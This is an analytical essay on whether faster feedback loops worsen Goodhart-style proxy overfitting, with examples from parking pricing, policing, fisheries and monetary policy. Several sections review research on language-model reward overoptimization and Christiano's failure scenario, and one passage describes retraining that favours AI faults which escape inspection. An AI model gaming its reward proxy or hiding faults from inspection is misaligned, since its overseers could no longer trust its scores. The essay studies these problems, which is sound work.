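# Does Faster Outcome Feedback Make the Optimization of Social Policy More Dangerous?

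## What faster feedback means, and when a measure is overfitted

Many public agencies and companies set policy by repeatedly acting, measuring the result and adjusting. Software has shortened that cycle, in some settings from years to hours. A shorter cycle might help an institution catch its mistakes. It might also help the institution improve the number it measures while what that number represents stays the same or gets worse. A third view is that speed itself matters little, and that the outcome depends on whether the institution moves faster than the people it affects.

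San Francisco's parking meters are a small, well-documented case. The city's transport agency, the SFMTA, wants drivers to find a space without circling the block or double-parking. Circling is hard to count because a car searching for a space looks like any other car in traffic, so the agency uses average occupancy, the share of metered spaces with a car in them. According to SFMTA's *Citywide Meter Rate Adjustments*, the agency estimates occupancy from meter payments, then raises the hourly rate by 25 cents on blocks above 80%, lowers it by 25 cents on blocks below 60%, and leaves the rest unchanged. It does this about once a quarter. One set of rates took effect on 20 October 2025, and the agency scheduled the next for 12 January 2026.

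Occupancy is a *proxy*, a quantity that an institution measures in place of a goal that is harder or slower to measure. *Proxy overfitting* means changing policy so that the proxy improves while the goal stalls or gets worse.

It is not clear whether San Francisco overfitted its proxy, average occupancy. For *Market-Priced Parking in Theory and Practice*, Manville and Chatman (2016) sent observers to about 40 block sides during the pilot that began in 2011, and recorded 13,431 parking sessions there and on nine comparison block sides. Where prices rose, average occupancy fell, as the agency intended, but the share of minutes with at least one free space did not change. Both can be true because average occupancy doesn't measure how the empty minutes are spread over time. In their example, ten spaces over three hours make 1,800 minutes of parking. If cars fill 1,200 of them, occupancy is 67%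 and the price does not change, whether about three spaces were always free or the block was full for two hours and empty for one.

On that evidence, the proxy improved but the goal did not. Millard-Ball, Weinberger and Hampshire (2014), in *Is the Curb 80% Full or 20% Empty?*, studied all 256 pilot blocks over two years and estimated that cruising fell by 50%. But they calculated cruising from occupancy data using a queueing model, so their estimate of the goal depends on the proxy. Manville and Chatman observed the street directly, but only on a few, mostly busy blocks. This kind of doubt is normal, because institutions use proxies when the goal is hard to observe, and that also makes overfitting hard to detect.

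### Four times

"Fast" can describe several parts of such a loop. The *update interval* is the time between policy changes, about twelve weeks for the San Francisco meters. The *feedback delay* is the time from an action to the first measured result that the institution uses to adjust its policy. The *response time* is how long people or rival firms take to adapt to a policy. The *outcome lag* is the time until the effects that matter, including harms, become visible.

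These differ greatly for a police patrol map. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of programme evaluations, describes a trial of forecasting software in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. A police server sent new crime reports to the software every hour. At four each morning, the software re-estimated its model from the previous 365 days of crime. It then ranked small areas by risk, and officers received twenty boxes, each 150 metres square, to patrol in a 12-hour shift. The update interval was therefore a day or less, and the feedback delay was about the same.

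People adapt more slowly than that. Sorg, Haberman and colleagues (2013), in *Foot Patrol in Violent Crime Hot Spots*, re-examined a Philadelphia experiment and found that the deterrent effect of foot patrols faded on beats that officers walked for 22 weeks, but not on beats they walked for 12. The effect may have faded because offenders learned, in which case they took months to adapt.

The outcome lag is even longer. Legewie and Farley (2022) cite an earlier New York study in which local surges of police modestly reduced violent crime but also lowered the test scores of Black boys of middle-school age. Chalkbeat's *Stop-and-frisk under Michael Bloomberg led more black students to drop out* (2020) reports similar research on street stops and later schooling. Software did not choose where police went in these studies, but a software-drawn map that sends officers to a neighbourhood could have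 effects that are just as slow to appear.

The table compares the patrol map with three other feedback loops. The values for those three are order-of-magnitude estimates for a typical case, and real systems vary widely.

| | Update interval | Feedback delay | Response time | Outcome lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol map | 12 to 24 hours | hours to a day | weeks to months | years |
| Online shop price | minutes to a day | minutes to a day | hours to weeks | months |
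| Video feed | seconds to days | seconds to minutes | days to months | months to years |
| Job programme | a year or more | months | months | several years |

A job programme may change its rules only a few times before its lasting effects show, while a patrol map or a video feed can change hundreds or thousands of times in that period.

Some public services now use AI in fast feedback loops. *Dubai Police's AI maps track emergencies and guide patrols in real time* (Ali, 2026) describes a platform that takes in live emergency reports and recommends where to position patrol cars and how to change their coverage areas. Human operators can redraw the boundaries. The force has a three-minute response target and tracks how quickly patrols arrive, which is a proxy for safety. In the United States, R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* finds that stand-alone crime prediction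 has largely receded and that vendors now include prediction in wider software suites. Other public feedback loops remain slow. *The Trade-Offs of Curbside Parking* (Nguyen and Tran, 2025) reports that cities that price parking by demand usually measure occupancy monthly or quarterly. San Francisco's pricing rule is simple enough to need no AI. Commercial software adjusts prices and feeds at the much shorter intervals shown in the table.

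### Three things called "faster feedback"

"Faster feedback" can mean seeing the same outcome sooner, changing policy more often, or replacing a late outcome with an early one. An argument about one of these may not hold for the others.

Suppose the SFMTA received its occupancy figures every night but still changed prices once a quarter. It would see outcomes sooner, but it would use the same measure and make the same number of decisions. This alone seems unlikely to produce overfitting, since the agency would not be optimizing the measure any harder.

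During the pilot, rates changed once every eight weeks and rose by at most 25 cents each time, so by Manville and Chatman's reckoning a block priced a dollar too low needed eight months to reach the right price. Weekly increases of the same size would take a month. But Manville and Chatman warn that drivers who find an unexpectedly high price might circle the block for a better deal, which the prices were supposed to prevent. The data would also have to be averaged over shorter periods. Manville and Chatman describe averages taken over six to eight weeks, and if prices changed weekly, most of each average would describe drivers who had faced an earlier price.

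In the remaining sense, feedback is faster because managers measure a different outcome that is available sooner. The managers of a job programme, for example, want lasting gains in earnings, which take years to observe, so they may judge the programme by how many participants have work after three months. That is an *early outcome*, a quickly available result that predicts a later one (statisticians call it a surrogate).

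Prompt measurement therefore helps an institution stop a harmful policy quickly only if it reveals the harm itself sooner. It doesn't help the job programme, whose managers learn about five-year earnings no sooner than before. Equally, an early outcome that misleads managers is no reason to oppose getting the earnings data faster. The three tend to occur together, because an institution that wants to update daily needs a measure that is available daily, and often only an early outcome is.

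Finer measurement can even improve a proxy. Millard-Ball and colleagues point out that the chance of finding a block full rises more and more steeply as occupancy climbs. An average of 85% over two weeks can therefore hide many hours when the block is full, while an average of 85% over a single hour can hide much less full time.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The usual name for trouble with proxies is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recount that several central banks in the early 1970s tried to control inflation by targeting monetary measures that had moved with it, and that in most cases the relationship then broke down. Goodhart wrote in 1975 that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Steele (1999),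 in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularity may be genuine, but that it depends on the institutions in place when the data were collected. The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later and is more sweeping. Neither version mentions speed, and both concern what this literature calls *optimization pressure*, which is how strongly a process selects or changes policies for a high proxy score.

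Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms.

The *regressional* variant comes from noise. Write the proxy as M = G + ε, where G is the goal and ε is random error with an average of zero. Whoever picks the highest M picks partly for high G and partly for lucky error. If both are normally distributed and independent, the expected goal for a policy that scores m is

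E[G | M = m] = μ + (m − μ) · σ²_G / (σ²_G + σ²_ε),

where μ is the average of G and the σ² terms are the variances of goal and error. With equal variances, half of any apparent advantage is luck. Millard-Ball, Weinberger and Hampshire (2013) describe this in the parking data. A random swing takes a block outside the target range, the rule changes the price, and occupancy more likely than not returns to the range in later months. An analyst who ignores this will credit the price.

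In this simple model, a higher proxy score still means a higher expected goal, though the gain is smaller than it seems, so noise alone is not overfitting as defined above. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results for less tidy distributions. In those results, selection stays useful when extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become relatively more common, harder selection stops helping and eventually lowers the expected goal.

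In the *extremal* variant, selection pushes the system out of the range where people learned the relationship. For example, a city might treat high occupancy as a sign of well-used kerb space. Drivers can still park easily when occupancy rises from 30% to 40%, but a rise from 90% to 100% leaves them circling. If the city had only ever seen half-empty streets, its data wouldn't show this problem.

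The *causal* variant arises when the institution's own action breaks the link between proxy and goal. For example, an education ministry that lowers the pass mark raises the pass rate without improving learning. This can happen without noise or cheating. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speed to site windmills but forgets that windmills slow the wind.

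In the *adversarial* variant, other people with different aims cause the damage. In the 2000s, England's health service set waiting-time targets for emergency departments. Some hospitals responded by keeping patients in queues of ambulances, or by putting stretchers in hallways and counting them as beds. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they were, according to research that Thomas and Uminsky cite.

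An institution can know the mechanisms and still not know whether its own proxy will fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause catastrophe, notes that stronger optimization does not always reduce performance on the target. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth tries to identify when it does, using a model from the computer scientists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In the model, resources are limited and the proxy counts only some of the things that matter. Maximizing the proxy eventually drives everything it leaves out to the lowest possible level, because any resources still spent on those things could have been used to raise the proxy.

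In one of Neth's examples, total value is x + y, the feasible states satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 with neither quantity below zero, and the proxy counts only x. If x and y both start at 3, the total is 6. At first x can rise to about 3.58 without reducing y, which brings the total to 6.58. After that, every gain in x reduces y, until y reaches zero and the total is about 4.25. If x and y both start at 2, the end point is the same, but it is a slight improvement on the initial total of 4. Whether optimizing the proxy does harm here depends on how much the unmeasured quantity, y, contributed to the total at the start. Neth's condition for harm is that some unmeasured quantity is now above its minimum, and any state with it at the minimum would be worse than the present one.

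The result holds only in the long run, and Neth says it implies nothing about rates. The model's steps are ordered but have no set duration. Faster feedback could bring an institution to the bad end point sooner, but one that stopped at 6.58 would have done well. Neth recommends stopping when true value starts to fall, but with a long outcome lag, nobody may notice the fall for years. The claim that speed makes Goodhart's law worse therefore needs a separate argument.

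### Conflicting interests and biased data

Some failures look like proxy overfitting and have different causes. Before the pilot, the SFMTA usually raised meter rates to bring in revenue. Suppose such a rise brings in the money and makes life harder for drivers. Nothing is wrong with the measure: the agency wanted revenue and got it. The trouble is a conflict of interests between the owner of the system and the people subject to it. (The interests need not clash. Nguyen and Tran estimate, from a model of drivers' choices, that San Francisco's demand-based rates bring in nearly 30% more than the most profitable uniform rate, with nearly 70% fewer cruising trips.)

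The same facts can support either diagnosis. Google once described hours spent on YouTube as a signal that viewers were happier with what they found. Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer, has said that this gave an advantage to conspiracy theories, since people who distrust the rest of the media keep watching. Google overfitted a proxy if its goal was happy viewers, but if the goal was advertising revenue, the system may have served its owner well at the viewers' expense. One test is whether the owner would want a different policy after seeing all the consequences. If so, the owner needs a better measure. Otherwise, a better measure might only make the policy more effective, and the remedy has to come from law, competition or bargaining.

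Biased data makes a measure inaccurate even before an institution starts optimizing for it. Thomas and Uminsky recount a study of which entries in medical records best predict a stroke. Accidental injuries and colonoscopies ranked high, which makes little medical sense. The researchers had data on who had seen a doctor and received a diagnosis, so their model was largely identifying people who use a lot of health care. The R Street Institute notes that police records have the same weakness, because they show where officers have looked. Overfitting, by contrast, requires a change of policy, and the gap between the proxy and the goal opens or widens as the institution optimizes for the proxy.

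When police use a crime map drawn from biased records to decide where to patrol, they record more offences in the neighbourhood it marks, and those records go into the next map. This is a *performative effect*, which means that acting on a prediction changes the world and therefore the later data. The new data can repeat the old error, and getting them sooner does not remove it.

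## The case that faster feedback makes proxy overfitting worse

In *In Defense of Slow Feedback Loops*, Hillel Wayne, who writes about software engineering, argues that fast feedback speeds up Goodhart's law. People optimize a measure by testing changes and keeping the ones that improve it, and faster results let them test more changes. Some changes raise the measure while hurting the goal, so testing more changes also finds more of these. Wayne adds that many harmful changes raise the measure only slightly. A team that measures once a week can't tell which of the week's changes helped, so it notices only large effects. "Slow loops trade efficiency for alignment", he writes, where alignment means the fit between the measure and the goal.

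Wayne's example is software testing. A unit test checks one small piece of a program and runs quickly, while an integration test checks whether the pieces work together and runs slowly. Programmers can make unit tests easier to pass by using simple stand-ins for the rest of the program, or by shaping their code to suit the tests. Either habit makes the tests a poorer guide to quality. But the two kinds of test also differ in what they measure, and a unit test that took an hour would have the same problem. Wayne himself calls his argument "mostly speculation" and says he does not know whether slow feedback loops help because they are slow. He also notes that people can game a slow loop. For example, a team that sees its list of bugs once a week can keep the list short by writing little new code. He proposes keeping the fast loops and adding one or two slow ones.

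Wayne's point about tiny gains depends more on volume than on speed. To detect a rise in a success rate from 50% to 51% by the usual statistical standards, an institution needs about 39,000 people in each of two groups. To detect a rise to 50.1%, it needs nearly four million in each. A large video service can quickly find that many viewers, but a job programme can't find that many participants, even if its results arrive promptly.

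In *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) argues that trial and error helps far more with goals that can be "easily measured over short time periods" than with other goals. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and see which ones work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he hopes for can't be done that way and requires understanding the question. Machine learning widens the gap between the two kinds of goals because it can try a huge number of strategies. Christiano also contrasts reducing reported crime with preventing crime.

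Christiano does not discuss the update interval, but his argument extends to it. Suppose a police force sees reported crime a day after it changes its patrols, and sees the effect on children's schooling after five years. If it moved from monthly to daily changes, it could run about 1,800 trials on reported crime in those five years instead of 60, but it would still get only one result on schooling. The force would become much better at lowering reported crime, perhaps partly by discouraging people from reporting it. Christiano expects people to notice such failures and repair the proxies for a while, but he fears the whole system will eventually become too complex for anyone to do this by reasoning alone.

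### More tries, and shorter ones

The regressional model shows how much harm extra tries can do. In this model, a policy's score is its true value plus an independent, normally distributed error. Suppose the true value and the error each have a mean of zero and a variance of one, and an institution tries n policies and keeps the one with the highest score. The expected winning score is √2 times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, and half of it, as before, comes from error.

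| Policies tried | Expected score of the winner | Expected true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

With more tries, the score overstates the winner's value by more, but the winner is also better. On these assumptions, Wayne is right that fast loops find more errors that inflate the score, but wrong that progress toward the goal gets worse.

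The model assumes that every trial is equally accurate, but shorter trials are usually less accurate. Suppose the error comes from random day-to-day variation and an agency has 910 days. If it runs ten trials of 91 days each, it gets the result in the first row. If it runs 910 one-day trials, each score uses 1/91 as much data, and the variance of the error rises from 1 to 91. The winning score is then about 31, but the winner's expected true value is only about 0.3. With the shorter trials, the agency reports a gain fourteen times as large but achieves less than a third as much. It could avoid this by waiting for more data before it chooses, even if it receives new figures every night.

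### When extreme errors are common

The outlook changes when errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, explains that under a normal distribution, a result at least four standard deviations above average has less than a 1% chance of being at least five above. Very high scores therefore tend to combine a fairly high true value with a fairly high error, because either one alone would have to be extraordinarily large to produce the same score. With heavy tails, a very high score nearly always comes from just one of the two, which is the error if the errors have the heavier tail.

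If the error ε is independent of the true value G and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then

E[G | G + ε ≥ t] → E[G] as t → ∞.

As the institution raises the bar t, the expected value of the policies that clear it rises at first, then falls back to that of a policy chosen at random. Thomas and Kwa call this "catastrophic". One reader objected that this outcome is not very bad, since the institution ends up where it started.

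In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a *weak* Goodhart's law, where further optimization is useless, from a *strong* one, where it is harmful. In one of their cases, the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, which has a very heavy tail. Among the top-scoring policies, those with higher scores then tend to have lower value. This happens because a worse policy needs a larger error to reach the top group, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the further the actual error tends to exceed it.

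For errors of this kind, they offer a rough limit on how selective an institution can safely be. If the proxy and the goal have a correlation of ρ across all policies, the institution should keep at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of them. That fraction is about 48% for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99, so even a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 isn't good enough to safely pick the best of ten policies. Safely picking the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

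Those figures depend heavily on the assumptions. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, where the goal also follows a power law, harm begins only when the institution keeps about one policy in four million. If the errors instead have their heaviest tail among the worst policies, the expected value of the selected policies can fall without limit, even though the error averages zero for every policy.

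Few institutions know how the errors in their measures are distributed, but researchers have studied this for *reward models*, which are AI models trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Developers use their scores as a proxy for quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, scored tens of thousands of texts with two such models and also searched for texts that would get extremely high scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, meaning that extreme errors are very rare. This counts against the worry for those two models, but it is little evidence about crime figures or exam results.

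Selection can also do harm when all the scores are normally distributed. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, studied systems that generate many answers to a mathematics or programming problem and keep the one with the highest reward-model score. Suppose correct answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers vary more. With a few tries, the averages decide and the winner is usually correct. With many tries, the spread decides and the winner is usually wrong. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

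n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. Across six reward models and nearly 2,900 combinations of problem and answering model, correct answers had higher average scores and wrong answers often had the larger variance.

This supports Wayne's argument better than heavy tails do. Suppose policies either work or don't, and the two groups' average scores are one point apart. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 among policies that work and 1.25 among those that don't, the turning point comes after about 3,000 tries. An institution that tries one policy a quarter would need 750 years to reach it, while one that tries a policy a day would need about eight. If the second standard deviation is 1.5, the turning point comes after about seven tries, and even the slower institution passes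 it within two years.

### When the proxy leaves out a cost

The errors discussed so far have been random measurement errors. A proxy that ignores a cost is wrong in a consistent direction, so averaging more data does not help. In Neth's example of limited resources, the total peaked at 6.58 and then fell to 4.25 as x, the only one of the two goods that the proxy counted, displaced y.

Suppose that, in this example, an agency raises x by 0.05 at each update and learns the total a year late. If it updates quarterly, it takes four steps past the peak before its figures show the first fall, and the total is still about 6.4. If it takes steps of the same size every week, x reaches its limit about three months after the peak, and the total then stays at 4.25 for nine months before the agency learns that it has fallen.

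The damage depends on how far the policy moves during the outcome lag, which is the size of each step multiplied by the number of updates in that time. If the weekly steps were a thirteenth as large, the agency would end up where the quarterly one did. San Francisco's parking meter rules limit both the size of each change and how often changes can be made. By this argument, frequent updating is dangerous when an institution updates more often without reducing the step size.

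The harm can also come from how a policy changes people. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever they have been watching. The proxy is a forecast of the user's satisfaction over 100 rounds, and it badly underestimates this habit. Across 100,000 settings of the recommender, the forecast and the true score had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the setting with the best forecast had a true score of 986, when the best available was 56,539. The settings differed in how far the recommendations moved after each reply from the user, and the one that failed moved them *less* than the best one did. The failure came from searching so many settings with a faulty forecast, not from adjusting quickly to the user. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not treat the example as compelling evidence about real recommenders.

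### Checking the same data again and again

A faster feedback loop may also reuse the same records. Suppose an agency has records of 10,000 past cases, half of them successes, in which nothing predicts who succeeded. It writes 1,000 rules that guess at random and scores each on the records. The best rule gets about 51.6% right, a small advantage over 50% that is due to chance.

Now suppose the agency uses those scores to design its next rule. It reverses every rule that did worse than chance, then takes a majority vote of all 1,000 on each case. The combined rule gets about 60% right on the old records and 50% on new cases. The agency never looked at an individual record, but each score contained a little information about the quirks of the old data, and the combined rule put that information together.

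Statisticians call the study of this problem *adaptive data analysis*. When an analyst tests k rules fixed in advance on N records, the amount by which the best score overstates that rule's true performance grows roughly as √(log k / N). When later rules build on earlier scores, it can grow much faster, as √(k / N). The second formula describes a worst case, and the error may be far smaller for an agency that has good reasons for the rules it tries.

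Whether speed makes this worse depends on where the data come from. Testing the combined rule on new cases reveals its flaws immediately, so an institution that tests each change on new people avoids this error, but one that revises its policy faster than new cases arrive can still make it. If managers had tested a new version of the Los Angeles patrol software each morning on the past year of crime records, two successive tests would have shared 364 of their 365 days.

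### Measured curves from language models

Most institutions cannot observe their goal, so they cannot plot it against the proxy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) constructed a goal they could observe by treating one large reward model's scores as the truth. They used that model to label the better answer in each pair of answers, and trained smaller reward models on the labels. Then they optimized answers against the smaller models' scores, which served as the proxy. The true score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing.

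They measured optimization pressure by *KL divergence*, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. With d as its square root, the true score followed

- R = d(α − βd) when they picked the best of n answers, and
- R = d(α − β log d) when they used reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the answering model in the light of its scores.

Here α determines the early gain and β determines how quickly overfitting reduces it. The researchers chose the first formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They point out that independent, normally distributed errors could not have produced the fall in the true score. Training the proxy on more data reduced the overfitting. A larger answering model gained less from optimization, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

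How much optimization pressure faster feedback adds depends on which of the two methods is used. For the best of n, KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so doubling the number of tries adds less than 0.7. OpenAI reports that on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached a divergence of about 10 before the true objective began to fall. Picking the best of n would take about 60,000 tries to reach the same divergence. If institutions only picked winners from a list, feedback ten times faster would add little pressure.

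In reinforcement learning each change builds on the last, and Gao and colleagues found that divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. An agency that keeps adjusting its current policy, as San Francisco does with its meter rates, is more like reinforcement learning than like best-of-n, which chooses among fixed candidates. The comparison is loose, since reinforcement learning also needed more divergence to do the same damage, but the best-of-n model probably understates how much pressure more frequent updates add.

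Later work has found similar curves elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits training methods that use no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of data to the picture. In their model the achievable gain in the true score grows roughly as

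√min(log M, K),

where K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit. They tested the dependence on data with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the predicted form explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best true score. Their advice is to let K grow in step with log M. If K grows faster, the optimizer risks overfitting the proxy.

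Applied to social policy, this is perhaps the best argument that speed is dangerous. M counts evidence about the goal itself. In a job programme, that evidence is earnings data, which arrives late and comes no sooner when managers start updating their rules every week. Faster feedback on the proxy then raises K without changing M. But these experiments varied optimization pressure, not time. An institution that applied the same pressure over ten years, with no new evidence about its goal, would follow the same curve more slowly.

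### Whether anyone would notice

The forum user Grue_Slinky, in *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, doubts that people would let matters go so far. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented an efficient method for solving linear optimization problems, and later used it to plan his own diet. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and ate sensibly. Grue_Slinky thinks people usually try a new tool widely, notice where it fails and stop, as Dantzig did, and that this rarely does much harm.

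Dantzig was protected, though, because the computer only recommended a diet and the fault was obvious before anyone ate anything. Software that acts on its own results within minutes removes the chance to reject a bad recommendation. When outcomes take a long time to appear, the fault can also go unnoticed. A diet short of one vitamin might have looked sensible and made him ill months later.

Grue_Slinky also asks why ease of measurement should be singled out, when machine learning equally favours problems with plenty of data. The two are hard to separate in fast loops, because a measure that arrives every minute soon supplies plenty of data. Another objection was that little evidence of Christiano's scenario had appeared by the end of the 2010s, although machine learning was already widely used.

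Some people regard biased policing software as such evidence. In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020), Sam Clarke uses it to explain why an institution might notice a problem and carry on. A police department has crime targets and a limited budget, and prediction software costs less than hiring staff to think through fairness. A chief who stopped using the software might see reported crime rise and his career suffer. Competition can have the same effect on companies and governments, because the first to give up a useful proxy falls behind.

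The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that the example may not show a failure of short-term incentives, because someone with complete control and a concern for the long term might still prefer the software to "higher crime, higher costs and only human bias". Clarke accepted the point, but answered that the choice should also depend on whether the software becomes entrenched or sets a precedent for later and more powerful systems. Shah's objection seems right about this example. Showing that the department chose badly would require knowing how much crime the software prevents and how much bias it adds to what officers would have shown anyway. The bias may also come from the police records rather than from optimization. Researchers have used simulations to study the separate question of whether daily updates amplify it.

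Repeated correction can make faults harder to notice. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* describes an organization that sees problems in its AI system and keeps retraining the system until it sees none. It may have removed the problems, or only their visible signs. Each round of correction favours faults that escape inspection, so an organization that runs more rounds per year may sooner reach a system that looks clean but is still faulty. The post acknowledges the objection that ordinary organizations reward people for hiding problems all the time and society has survived. But ordinary organizations also face audits, courts and elections, which examine things the organization did not choose to measure. Those checks do not speed up when internal feedback does, so more rounds of correction take place between checks.

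## The case that faster feedback makes policy safer

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping a quantity near a target, treats delay as a danger. Someone who acts on old readings keeps correcting an error after it is gone, which can turn a small error into a large one. On this view, an institution becomes safer when it learns the results of its actions sooner.

A simple model shows the problem. Let x(t) be the gap between a quantity and its target at step t. At each step a controller corrects by a fraction k of the gap, but its latest reading is d steps old, so

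x(t+1) = x(t) − k · x(t−d).

Matsunaga, in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, credits earlier mathematicians with the exact condition for the gap to die away:

0 < k < 2 cos(dπ / (2d + 1)).

The ceiling on k is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step and about 0.62 with a delay of two, so a controller with k = 0.8 behaves very differently in the three cases. The table starts from a gap that has stood at 100 for some time.

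| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 100 | 20 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delay of 1 | 100 | 20 | −60 | −76 | −28 | 33 | 55 | 29 | −15 | −38 | −26 |
| Delay of 2 | 100 | 20 | −60 | −140 | −156 | −108 | 4 | 129 | 215 | 212 | 109 |

With current readings, the gap almost disappears in three steps. With a delay of one step, the controller corrects by 80 twice before its readings show any effect, so it overshoots, but the swings get smaller. With a delay of two, it corrects by 80 three times first, and the swings grow. By step 13 the gap is −320. A smaller k would prevent this, but the gap would close more slowly.

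In the model, seeing results sooner also has a different effect from updating policy more often. Suppose an agency's figures arrive two quarters late. If it updates quarterly, it can correct by up to 62% of the gap each time without losing stability. If it updates weekly with the same lag, the delay is 26 steps and the ceiling falls to about 5.9% a week. That adds up to 77% over 13 weeks, only a little more than before. If the agency then halves the delay, the weekly ceiling nearly doubles, to 11.6%. Seeing results sooner therefore lets the agency correct its policy much harder, while updating more often barely helps by itself and does harm if the agency doesn't make each correction smaller.

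*PipeMare* (2019) uses the same equation as a simple model of training a neural network across many processors, where some corrections are based on an outdated version of the network. *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier for Large-Scale Asynchronous Pipeline Parallel* (2026) proves that an outdated correction differs from an up-to-date one by at most L · η · τ, where L measures how sharply the right correction can change as the network changes, η is the step size and τ is the delay. A short delay therefore does little harm if the steps are small.

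Fisheries are one case where an overshoot can't be undone. *Optimality and Sustainability of Delayed Impulsive Harvesting* (Lawson and Braverman, 2022) studies a model in which fish multiply between harvests and managers set each quota as a fixed share of an earlier count. Using old counts does not lower the best sustainable yield, but it can make that yield unstable. Near the best stock level, the model behaves like the delayed controller, with the harvested share as k.

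Suppose a fast-growing fish stock could reach 1,000 tonnes, and the best quota is 70% of the count. In a steady state, there are 769 tonnes before each harvest and 231 after it. If the stock starts slightly high, at 300 tonnes after a harvest, it settles within a few seasons when quotas are based on current counts. When the counts are two seasons old, the stock swings more and more widely until the fifteenth harvest, when the quota is 547 tonnes and only 533 tonnes of fish are left. That harvest takes every fish, so the stock cannot recover, whereas the controller in the table could still recover from a gap of −320.

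These models concern overcorrection, not proxy overfitting. In the fishery, managers care about the number of fish and measure it directly. If x were instead the gap between a proxy and its target, prompt readings would bring the proxy smoothly to its target whether or not the policy achieved its goal. The models also leave out people who change their behaviour in response to the policy.

### Friedman's lags

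Milton Friedman made the best-known argument about delay in public policy. *What Do We Know About Long and Variable Lags?* (2015) quotes his finding, from work with the economist Anna Schwartz, that over 18 business cycles the growth of the money stock peaked on average about 16 months before business did. The lag varied from case to case. A central bank that tries to end a recession may therefore feed the next boom, and Friedman concluded that attempts to smooth the cycle could make it worse. He wanted the money supply to grow at a fixed rate whatever the economy was doing, which in the controller's terms means setting k to zero because nobody could shorten d.

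Better computers seem to have done little to shorten the lag between a change in monetary policy and its effect on inflation. Batini and Nelson, in *The Lag from Monetary Policy Actions to Inflation*, examined British and American data from 1953 to 2001 and found that policy still took more than a year to have its peak effect on inflation, despite advances in information processing. The Atlanta Fed's *Can 1970s Help Inform Future Path of Monetary Policy* (2022) cites other estimates of 18 months to two years. A central bank could receive inflation figures every hour and still wait that long to learn what its last decision did. As Cagan and Schwartz note, a long "outside lag" between a change in the money stock and its effects can cancel the flexibility a central bank gains from being able to change the money stock quickly.

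The economist Scott Sumner disputes the evidence that monetary policy takes effect only after a long lag. In a passage quoted in *Sumner on Why Friedman Was Too Klingian*, he argues that economists often misjudge when policy changed. When the date is clear, as with the devaluation of the dollar in 1933, he finds that the effects came quickly. If he is right, part of the lag is a measurement error that better data could remove.

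Friedman also blamed institutions for part of the delay. He wrote, in an article quoted by the American Institute for Economic Research, that inertia and politics "inhibit the ready reversal" of policies that turn out to be wrong. Software could shorten this part of the delay by applying a rule that cancels a failing change automatically, without waiting for an official to admit a mistake.

### Small steps

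If nobody can predict a policy's effects well, one response is to make small changes and watch the results. The philosopher Karl Popper called this piecemeal social engineering. According to the encyclopedia entry of that name, he thought that reforms should be small and that reformers should keep amending them as they learn from experience. He also thought that plans for a whole new society were bound to fail, because society depends on the growth of knowledge, which nobody can predict.

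Popper also warned against reforms so large that nobody can tell which causes had which effects, because that ignorance would prevent learning. Hillel Wayne, by contrast, thinks that not knowing which small change raised the score protects the goal. Both can be right, because knowing which change moved the measure is useful when the measure follows the goal and harmful when it doesn't.

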